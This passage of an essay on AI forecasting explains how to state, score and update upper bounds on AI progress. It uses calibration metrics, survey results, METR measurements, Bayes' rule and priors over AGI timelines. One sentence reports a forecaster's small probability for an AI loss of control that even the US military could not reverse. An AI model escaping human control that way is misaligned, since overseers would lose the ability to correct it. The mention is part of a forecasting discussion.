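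### RCP8.5 and business as usual

Climate scientists have argued for years over how to read a high-end scenario called RCP8.5. It is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that researchers developed around 2010 for use in climate models. In this pathway, human activity adds about 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. RCP8.5 sat at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios published at the time that assumed no climate policy.

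That 90th percentile is a rank among published scenarios, not a probability. If modellers had written more high-emissions scenarios, it would have been higher, although nothing about the future would have changed. The developers did not say how likely each pathway was.

RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and had the highest emissions of the four pathways, so many researchers and journalists used it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing new. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature in 2020 that this was misleading. RCP8.5 required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, and they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with almost 5°C under RCP8.5.

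Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%, and concluded that it was the best of the four pathways for planning through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match at mid-century depended on implausibly high emissions from land use.

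Hausfather and Peters had the better case about business as usual, which is a claim about the whole century. The emissions pathways are close together in their early years, so fifteen years of matching emissions reveal little about 2100. Similarly, the most dramatic changes in AI 2027 come in 2027, so even if 2025 and 2026 went roughly as described, that would reveal little about whether the rest would follow.

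Treating a high-end case as the expected one also distorts how people judge the actual outcome. Ordinary changes in the energy market can look like a major success for climate policy when compared with RCP8.5. Similarly, AI progress that exactly matched the AI 2027 authors' median forecasts would look like a slowdown next to their scenario. RCP8.5 is still a sensible choice for testing whether a sea wall would survive severe climate change, as long as nobody presents the result as the likely outcome.

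### What a usable statement contains

Readers can use an upper bound if they know what it measures, what date it applies to, how likely it is to be exceeded, what the forecast assumes, who will judge the outcome, and what the median forecast is. Each of the statements about AI in this section left out several of these details.

| | AI 2027 launch post | Anthropic's web page, March 2025 | Altman, October 2025 |
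|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Superintelligence, among other milestones | Powerful AI, described but with no test | Intern-level assistant, with no test |
| Date | Early 2028 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | September 2026 |
| Probability | "80th percentile" | "We expect" | "Plausible" |
| Condition | None | None | None |
| Judge | None | None | None, later OpenAI |
| Median | 2028 for Kokotajlo, for the start of very rapid progress | None | None |

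The quantity should be one that a sceptic and an enthusiast would measure the same way. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this had not come true by the autumn, but he also doubted that it was worth measuring. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by then, yet staff put the resulting speed-up at only 20–40%. A statement that uses a task-based measure needs a success rate and a rule about human help, as is clear from the argument over OpenAI's intern. It should also specify whether unreleased models count.

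Giving a calendar date avoids the guesswork Greenblatt had to do with "early 2027", and giving a number avoids similar guesswork about the probability. One reader of the AI Futures Project's correction recommended a standard vocabulary, in which phrases such as "likely" stand for agreed ranges of probability. Intelligence agencies use such lists, and they are better than nothing, but most newspaper readers don't know the ranges. "A 10% chance" is also shorter than most of the hedges it would replace, so an editor has less reason to cut it.

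The condition should be something people can check without looking at the outcome, such as whether a government has restricted large training runs. The judge should be someone other than the developer, named in advance and with access to the developer's best internal model. This is harder to arrange than the rest because companies have to agree. A forecaster who can't get an outside judge can at least publish the test beforehand.

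Forecasters should state the median in the same sentence as the upper bound, or in the next one. If they later revise the forecast, they should give the old and new values of both. The AI Futures Project would have had much less to correct if its first announcement of the new model had put "median: 2028, now December 2030" beside Kokotajlo's name.

This invented example includes all of this in four sentences: "We think there is a 10% chance that by December 31, 2027, some company's AI, released or not, will complete at least half of a fixed set of week-long research tasks without human help. Our median date for this is March 2029. Both figures assume that no government restricts large training runs before then. An outside evaluator already holds the tasks and will publish the result." A headline could shorten this to "10% chance by the end of 2027, even odds by March 2029" and still be accurate.

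## How often such bounds have held

Few forecasters have published enough upper bounds on AI progress for anyone to check how often those bounds hold. The record is mostly medians, plus a few fuller distributions from individuals and some lists of what AI would not do by a given date. Forecasters have recently come close on many benchmark scores, but they underestimated revenue and probably how much AI would speed up AI research. Extrapolations from benchmarks have greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can handle in ordinary work.

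### Breach counts and pinball loss

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes exceeded their bounds. If a forecaster publishes twenty 90th-percentile forecasts, about two outcomes should exceed them. This count doesn't measure the size of each miss, though, and a forecaster can avoid misses altogether by setting absurdly high bounds.

Pinball loss, also called quantile loss, penalises a ceiling for being too high as well as too low. For a forecast q at quantile level t and an outcome y, it is:

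t × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − t) × (q − y) if y is at or below q

A lower total is better. For a 90th-percentile forecast, each hour the outcome is above the ceiling adds 0.9 to the total, and each hour below adds 0.1. These penalties have the same nine-to-one ratio as the planner's in the earlier example, so a forecaster minimises her expected total by stating her true 90th percentile.

Suppose two forecasters, Cleo and Dev, answer ten similar questions about time horizons. Cleo's 90th percentile is always 20 hours and Dev's is always 60 hours. Each outcome is either 15 or 30 hours.

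| | Cleo (20 hours) | Dev (60 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the outcome is 15 hours | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss when the outcome is 30 hours | 9 | 3 |
| Total if one outcome in ten is 30 hours | 13.5 | 43.5 |
| Total if four outcomes in ten are 30 hours | 39 | 39 |

If one outcome in ten is 30 hours, outcomes exceed Cleo's ceiling once, as they should, and never exceed Dev's, but Dev's loss is three times as large as Cleo's. Cleo's ceiling remains the better one until outcomes exceed it four times in ten. With real time horizons, errors are better measured in doublings than in hours, because one or two very long horizons can dominate a total measured in hours.

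Both methods need many separate tests, but one fast year can breach many ceilings on AI at once. Statisticians allow for this by calculating the effective number of tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between any two breaches. Ten questions count as ten tests if ρ is 0, but as only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, a calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of seeing all ten ceilings breached and a 90% chance of seeing none breached.

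### Surveys and tournaments

The best-known early miss was on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. In 2021, when the best score was about 7%, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger exercise in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another for four months, until the end of October, a month before ChatGPT came out. For some questions they gave 5th and 95th percentiles as well as medians.

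Hadshar, writing with the Institute, compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of spending with Epoch AI's estimates. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Some forecasters had argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and others had argued that technology companies were cutting back.

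The forecasters' ceilings on spending growth look worse. From the superforecasters' high and low percentiles for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar inferred that spending would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while the experts' range was 5.7% to 19.5%. At 11% a year, spending rises only 15-fold in 26 years. When Epoch studied the limits on training in 2024, compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch expected new chips to be 44% faster each year. At those rates, a developer needs about 2.8 times as much chip time every year, so if the price of chip time stays the same, spending rises 15-fold in under three years. The 11% ceiling could still hold through 2050, but only if spending stopped growing within the first three years.

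Forecasts for 2025 did better. The AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, collected forecasts from 421 people around the end of 2024. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
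|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
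| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The FrontierMath forecast was less successful than it looks. Because of the faulty problems described earlier, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on that version. The actual score of 40.7% was therefore about 70% of what was possible, and without the faulty problems the median forecast would probably have been too low. Some respondents also benefited from seeing OpenAI's o3 raise the record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open.

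Respondents underestimated revenue the most, expecting only about half the actual figure, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. In proportional terms, this accounts for nearly half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed two- to threefold growth.

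The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the increases were independent, these forecasts would put the chance of all three at only 12%. But better models push up all three ratings, so the outcome is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

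Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third of the 421. She reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, which was off by almost half. Since she still came third, most of her competitors must have missed on revenue too, and having 421 forecasters gives little protection against an error that nearly all of them share.

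### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra also made the forecast, discussed earlier, that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. She published it in January with several others.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Progress during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | About 17 hours in spring, then unclear |
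| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not given | 169 | Not given | 161 in August |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | About $55 billion in April, without xAI |

Her range for time horizons was narrow. When she wrote, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes. A year of doubling every seven months would raise that to about 16 hours, and a year of doubling every four months to about 39. These are almost exactly her 20th and 80th percentiles, so her range covers little more than the difference between two known trends. It leaves hardly any room for error in the starting measurement or for progress faster than the recent pace.

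By March she thought the forecast much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, which she had considered extremely unlikely in January. If her January distribution was a normal curve in doublings, it gave that outcome about a 1% chance.

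That was a change of mind and doesn't mean the bound had been exceeded. It is unclear from METR's measurements whether it was exceeded later. Of METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the lowest was 11 hours, below Cotra's 20th percentile, and the other two were far above her 80th. Cotra had partly anticipated this problem, warning when she gave her 80th percentile that METR would probably not be able to measure horizons that long.

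Her median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks close so far. At 15 points a year, the index would rise from 161 in August to about 167 by the end of December, two points below her forecast. Revenue grew faster than her median required. To be on course for $110 billion, it needed to reach about $42 billion by the end of March, and Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at around $55 billion at the start of April.

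Cotra also listed five things she thought AI would still be unable to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI can almost certainly do this already, since it now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But at 80% confidence she expected to be wrong about one of the five, so this error alone doesn't count against her calibration.

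She gave much lower probabilities to four extreme outcomes, from 10% for nearly full automation of AI research to 0.5% for a loss of control that even the US military could not reverse. If none of them happens by December 31, that will be closer to one successful forecast than to four, because most of the ways she thought the other three could happen began with automated research.

### The speed-up of AI research

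Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

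Greenblatt's published estimate was for the start of April, not the whole year. He thought AI tools were worth as much to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast, but that they made overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only part of overall progress. METR's estimate is for six months later and covers only Anthropic, which Greenblatt thought was getting the largest speed-up.

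Causes other than AI also contributed to the factor of two, although METR thought AI probably accounted for most of it. If so, in proportional terms, AI alone multiplied the pace by at least 1.4 (1.4 × 1.4 is about 2), which is above Greenblatt's range. But METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration was only 1.3, in which case AI's part could be as small as 1.14. Greenblatt's range was probably too low for Anthropic by October, but METR's evidence doesn't rule it out.

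The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The findings are compatible if Anthropic spent more on things such as staff and experiments. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

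People's impressions of their own productivity are a poor way to grade these forecasts. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Greenblatt had explained in April why such answers come out high. People have moved towards tasks that AI does well, including some they would never have attempted alone, so their current work would take far longer without it. He thought this question might produce a figure between 3 and 20. He got his figure of 1.6 by asking how much faster people would have to work to accept the extra speed in place of the AI tools. A forecast that productivity would rise at most fivefold could therefore be right or wrong depending on which question was used.

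### A sceptic's list for 2027

A prediction that AI will not do something by a certain date is also an upper bound. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), a reply to the AI 2027 scenario, makes about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, most of them about what AI will not do. Several already look doubtful.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
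| AI does not generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Wrong |
| Most people accept that large language models are reaching a plateau | Unlikely to come true |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Probably wrong at leading AI companies |
| AI is not meaningfully self-improving | Doubtful, at least at Anthropic |

AI's mathematical proofs are enough to refute the prediction about breakthroughs, and METR's November results show no plateau. On software, Greenblatt estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times, which is substantial, although engineers at AI companies probably gain more than most programmers. Whether the prediction in the last row held depends on what "self-improving" means. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than working independently. Lunt gave no probabilities, so his calibration can't be scored.

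Most of these predictions follow from one argument. Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, such as recalling facts and following logical steps, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. He thought large language models were good only at shallow thinking. They pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word and then discard most of their intermediate work, which he thought made it hard for them to explore many ideas and backtrack when one failed. He therefore expected them to level off until developers found a different design.

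Proofs of theorems that had defeated mathematicians are strong evidence against this argument, because nobody could have solved those problems by remembering the answer. A weaker version may still hold, because models did worse at work that needs judgment in METR's November tests, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the argument fails, many of Lunt's predictions are likely to fail too, so the list provides much less independent evidence than its length suggests.

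### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The clearest overestimates have come from treating a benchmark's time horizon as the length of the real jobs AI can do. Naam compared extrapolated horizons with agents' performance inside Google and OpenAI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

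Some of this gap exists because METR times its tasks using skilled people who are new to the particular code. Someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a three- or fourfold difference, which is plausible because real requests are much messier than benchmark tasks.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest otherwise. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46%. If the odds of success fell with task length at the same rate in both months, the agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, doubled about every three months and reached about two hours. That growth is as fast as recent benchmark trends. Better models can't do much about impossible requests or broken tools, so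 these failures hold down the 80% horizon even while the 50% horizon grows quickly.

Whether an upper bound holds can depend more on the kind of work than on the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the best coding models of late 2025 significantly exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. He came to expect that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But for a random sample of engineering tasks at Anthropic, weighted by value, he guessed in April that AI outperformed the company's engineers about half the time on tasks that took them five hours. An upper bound of 40 hours would be far too low for the easily checked tasks and far too high for the Anthropic sample.

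### Which misses people hear about

Published examples make ceilings look less reliable than they are, because people are more likely to write about a striking miss than about a ceiling that held. Suppose forecasters publish 100 well-calibrated 90th-percentile ceilings, and outcomes exceed ten of them. If commentators write about half of the breaches and one in twenty of the ceilings that held, readers will see five breaches and four or five successes. They might well conclude that such ceilings fail half the time. Cotra's March article, for example, was about the forecast she thought had gone badly wrong, and didn't discuss her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is on course to be nearly right.

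Grading forecasts before their deadline also skews the record toward failures, because an upper bound can fail at any time but can't be confirmed until the deadline. Lunt's prediction about scientific breakthroughs has already failed, while his prediction about automated research could still fail in the next year. Anyone who counted only the settled predictions would find that all of them had failed.

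Forecasters can avoid both problems by fixing a list of questions in advance and grading them all on the same date, as the AI Digest did for 2025. But one of its eleven questions, whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

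## What a missed date should do to a forecast

Long before anyone can grade a forecaster's whole list, some of its dates will pass without the capability arriving. How much a miss should change her mind depends on how likely she thought arrival was by that date, and on how likely people with other views thought it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, combines the two. For two models of AI progress, A and B:

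new odds of A against B = old odds × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

Odds are the ratio of two probabilities, so at even odds a reader gives each model 50%.

### Why an unreached ceiling is weak evidence

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of reaching some milestone by a certain date under model A and a 1% chance under model B. Someone who believes A would treat the date as an upper bound on progress. If AI reaches the milestone in time, the odds of A against B rise tenfold (0.10/0.01), but if it doesn't, they fall by only about 9% (0.90/0.99). A reader who started at even odds would be 91% sure of A if AI met the date and still 48% sure if it missed.

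This imbalance doesn't favour A, because the reader expected arrival only 5.5% of the time. A rare large gain for A balances a common small loss, so the reader's average belief afterwards is still 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this principle in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The principle implies that a forecaster who would have treated arrival as support for her model must treat non-arrival as evidence against it, even if the evidence is very weak.

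A forecast can drift steadily downward without violating the principle. Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that when an event could happen at any time before a deadline, its probability will very likely be slightly lower tomorrow than today, with a small chance of being much higher. A forecaster who tries to get ahead of the decline by going straight to zero will be overconfident.

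When a date given a 10% chance passes without the milestone, the model's odds relative to any rival fall by at most a tenth. Even if the rival gave non-arrival a probability of 100%, the odds are multiplied by 0.90/1.00. Missing a date that the model made likely lowers its odds much more. If the chance of arrival was 80% under model A and 20% under model B, non-arrival would cut the odds of A relative to B to a quarter of their previous value. It would take about fifteen unreached ceilings like the one above, all on unrelated questions, to lower the odds that much.

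Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder shows the whole range.

| No Automated Coder by the end of | Chance he gave to arrival by then | Most that his odds against any rival can fall |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | By a tenth |
| November 2027 | 50% | By half |
| April 2030 | 90% | By nine-tenths |

The effect of a miss also depends on what probability a vague forecast meant. If Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, a miss will cut the odds of its view against Greenblatt's 6% forecast almost in half (0.50/0.94). If it meant "could", with a 25% chance, the odds will fall by only about a fifth (0.75/0.94).

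*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, they will overreact when an upper bound isn't reached and underreact when a median forecast is missed.

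### A fast view and a slow view

Most forecasters give some credence to more than one model. Take one who gives 30% weight to a fast view, under which a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date, and 70% to a slow view, under which it has a 5% chance. Her overall chance of arrival is:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%

If the date passes without an arrival, the weight on the fast view becomes:

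(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%

An arrival would have raised the weight on the fast view to 84%. How far a miss lowers that weight depends on the slow view as well as the fast one. If the milestone had a 40% chance even under the slow view, a miss would be less expected under that view too, and the weight on the fast view would fall only to 22%.

Now suppose that several more periods of the same length pass, with the same 60% and 5% chances in each.

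| Periods without arrival | Weight on the fast view | Chance of arrival in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |

The chance per period stays constant under each view, but the forecaster's own chance falls by about two-thirds because she is learning which view is right. This assumes the date was missed because progress was slow, rather than because, say, a company held a model back.

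### How far a quiet year moves the median

Many forecasters publish a median date instead of weights on rival views. To see how it should move, let S(t) be the chance that the milestone has still not arrived after t years. After one year without it, the chance of still waiting at time t is S(t)/S(1), so the new median is the time m at which:

S(m) = S(1) / 2

The answer depends on the shape of the forecast. In this table, all medians are in years from the original forecast.

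| Shape | S(t) | Original median | After one quiet year | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over ten years | 1 − t/10 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Constant hazard rate | 2^(−t/4) | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Heavy tail | 1/(1 + t/4) | 4 | 6 | 12 |

When a year passes without the predicted event, the forecaster removes the probability assigned to that year, and the median moves later, past half that amount of the original probability. The uniform forecast put 10% on every year, so the median moves past another 5%, or half a year. The heavy-tailed forecast put 20% on the first year, so the median moves past another 10%. Because the years just after the old median hold only about 5% each, that is a shift of about two years.

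Each forecast also implies a different trend in the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the next short period given that it hasn't happened yet. If a year passes without arrival, the chance of arrival in the following year rises from 10% to 11% under the uniform forecast, stays at 16% under the constant hazard, and falls from 20% to 17% under the heavy tail.

A uniform forecast suits someone who thinks a limited amount of work remains and developers will certainly finish it within ten years. She might believe, for example, that a milestone needs a certain amount of computing power and that companies will have it by then. On her view, less work remains after each year that passes without the milestone.

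The hazard can rise much more steeply than this if progress has to pass through visible stages. The forum post *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* uses the example of whether India, with an estimated 160 nuclear warheads, would have 200 by the end of 2023. India has to build the 161st before the 200th, so arrival is much more likely late in the period than early. A forecaster who starts the year at 5% should be at 2.5% by the middle of the year if the hazard is constant, but still at 4.4% if it rises with the square of time. Milestones that depend on time horizons are similar, because a model with a one-hour horizon is unlikely to be followed directly by one with a one-month horizon. If such a milestone doesn't arrive in the early years of a forecast, that is almost no evidence of delay.

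A constant hazard suits someone who thinks AI depends on one missing idea, which a researcher could have in any year, and who is sure of the yearly chance. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that chance for a technology nobody has built.

The heavy tail suits a forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose she believes the hazard is constant but doesn't know its value, and her beliefs about that value follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 25% a year. Averaging over the possible values gives a probability of exactly 1/(1 + t/4) that the problem is still unsolved after t years. Each year without a solution makes the high values less plausible, so the expected wait grows.

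Readers can roughly identify the shape of a published forecast by dividing the wait until its 90th percentile by the wait until its median. The ratio is 1.8 for a uniform forecast, 3.3 for a constant hazard and 9 for the heavy-tailed curve above. For the August forecasts of an Automated Coder, it was about 3 for Kokotajlo, 10 for Halstead and 13 for Lifland. For each year that passes without an Automated Coder or other relevant news, Kokotajlo's median should move later by about a year, and the other two by about two years or more. The medians should move more slowly in the first few months, because all three forecasts put their 10th percentiles later than these simple curves would.

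In practice, a period without the predicted event also brings other news. By November, Lifland expected faster progress than he had in August, although no Automated Coder had arrived.

### The hope function

Someone who is waiting for an event may feel both that it must be getting closer and that it may never come. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, showed that both feelings can be right. In their main example, a man is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in his desk. It is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers, so each drawer has a 10% chance of holding it. The man opens the drawers one by one.

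| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

It helps to picture ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two outside it. After four empty drawers, six places remain and four of them are in the desk. The next drawer therefore has a one-in-six chance and the desk as a whole has four in six. In general, with n drawers, a starting chance L that the letter is in the desk, and i empty drawers so far:

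chance for the next drawer = L / (n − iL)

chance for the whole desk = (n − i)L / (n − iL)

The same reasoning works with years in place of drawers. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, spread evenly, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If four years pass without it, her probability that it arrives in the next year rises from 10% to 17%, while her probability that it arrives by the original deadline falls from 80% to 67%. The writer Gwern, who transcribed the chapter, uses this result in *Hope function* to answer a common jibe about technology forecasts, arguing that people who still expect AI soon after earlier dates have passed are not necessarily being irrational.

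The defence holds only if each empty drawer is ruled out for good, though, because that is why the chance for the next drawer rises. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. After four failures, her chance of success on the next try has fallen from 10% to 8.8%, and the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 70%. For AI, the effect of a quiet year depends on whether it shortened a limited list of obstacles. Success becomes more likely the following year if researchers solved several of the known problems, and less likely if they were waiting for an idea that nobody had.

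People find even the simple version hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students questions about the desk and about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Only 12 saw that the short-term chance rises while the overall chance falls, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" In about two-thirds of the answers, students kept either the overall chance or the chance per drawer fixed at its starting value.

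Students did better when the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group got all the numbers right, but none of them could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. A forecaster can likewise list the years after her deadline, and "never", as locked drawers that keep their probability while she crosses off the open ones.

### Learning from decades without success

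The man at the desk knew his assistant's habits. Someone who has no idea how likely AI is in a given year could try to learn this from the record of failure alone. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, is the classic method. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at:

1 / (n + 2)

This is the share of successes she would have seen if she had already observed one success and one failure before she began. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College conference that founded the field of AI. No one had built AGI in the 64 years to 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

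Davidson did not believe this figure. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time, and counting monthly tries instead of yearly ones raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%.

He replaced the rule with a more flexible one. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is:

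1 / (N + n/v)

The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds her starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance starts at 1 in 100 and a hundred years of failure follow. If v is 1, the chance falls to 1 in 200. If v is 10, it falls only to 1 in 110. Laplace's rule is the special case in which the starting chance is 1 in 2 and v is 1.

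When v is 1, this is the heavy-tailed curve from the earlier table, and N − 1 is the median wait in years at the start. A median of four years corresponds to a first-year chance of one in five. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems had taken and chose a first-year chance of 1 in 300 for AGI, which gives a 4% chance by 2036. He also measured progress by researchers' working years and by computing power, both of which were growing fast. He combined these with calendar years to get a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

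### What the failures can rule out

A long run of failures is strong evidence against the most optimistic views but almost none against moderate ones. In a 2012 paper quoted in the transcript of the hope-function chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined that the toss of a weighted coin each year decides whether AI arrives. If the chance of AI were 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. At 1% a year, 56 years without AI would be unsurprising, and at one in a million it would be nearly certain. Those 56 years therefore do little to distinguish an expected wait of a century from one of a million years.

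Davidson found the same pattern when he started in 1956 with equal weight on first-year chances of AGI of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020, the weight on 1 in 10 had fallen from 33% to 7%, while the weight on 1 in 100 was 36% and on 1 in 1,000 was 56%. The failures also made it more likely that AGI is impossible, especially for people who had expected it quickly. Someone who started with a 20% chance that AGI was impossible would have reached 67% by 2020 if her first-year chance was 1 in 10, but only 23% if it was 1 in 300.

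Davidson concluded that 64 years of failure to build AGI could not justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone with a much lower figure must have started out expecting AGI to take centuries. This is a useful reply to people who argue that AGI will not arrive soon because researchers have been trying for so long.

### Objections to Davidson's method

A commenter on a forum copy of Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless, arguing that AGI had no clear "first trial" and that nobody could give one a sensible probability or tie it to the success of later trials. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to build a probability curve over the total effort AGI will take, and that a forecaster can judge the curve directly, for example by asking whether even odds of success within about 300 years seemed reasonable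 in 1956. That answers the conceptual complaint but doesn't make the number any less subjective, and Davidson thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

The assumption of a constant chance per year is also plainly false, since nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1956. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success was much lower in the first decades but later came within a factor of two of the chance under his simpler rule. The models contain no information about how many steps remain, so after enough time there could easily be only one left.

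Another objection would move the forecast date earlier. A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the number of people who think about AI timelines has been growing. If it grows exponentially until AI arrives, most of these people will live shortly before the arrival, so a typical one should expect AI soon. The argument assumes that you can treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever ask the question, an assumption many philosophers reject. People who used the argument in any earlier period of growing interest in AI would also have wrongly expected AI soon, although a defender could reply that there were far fewer of them.

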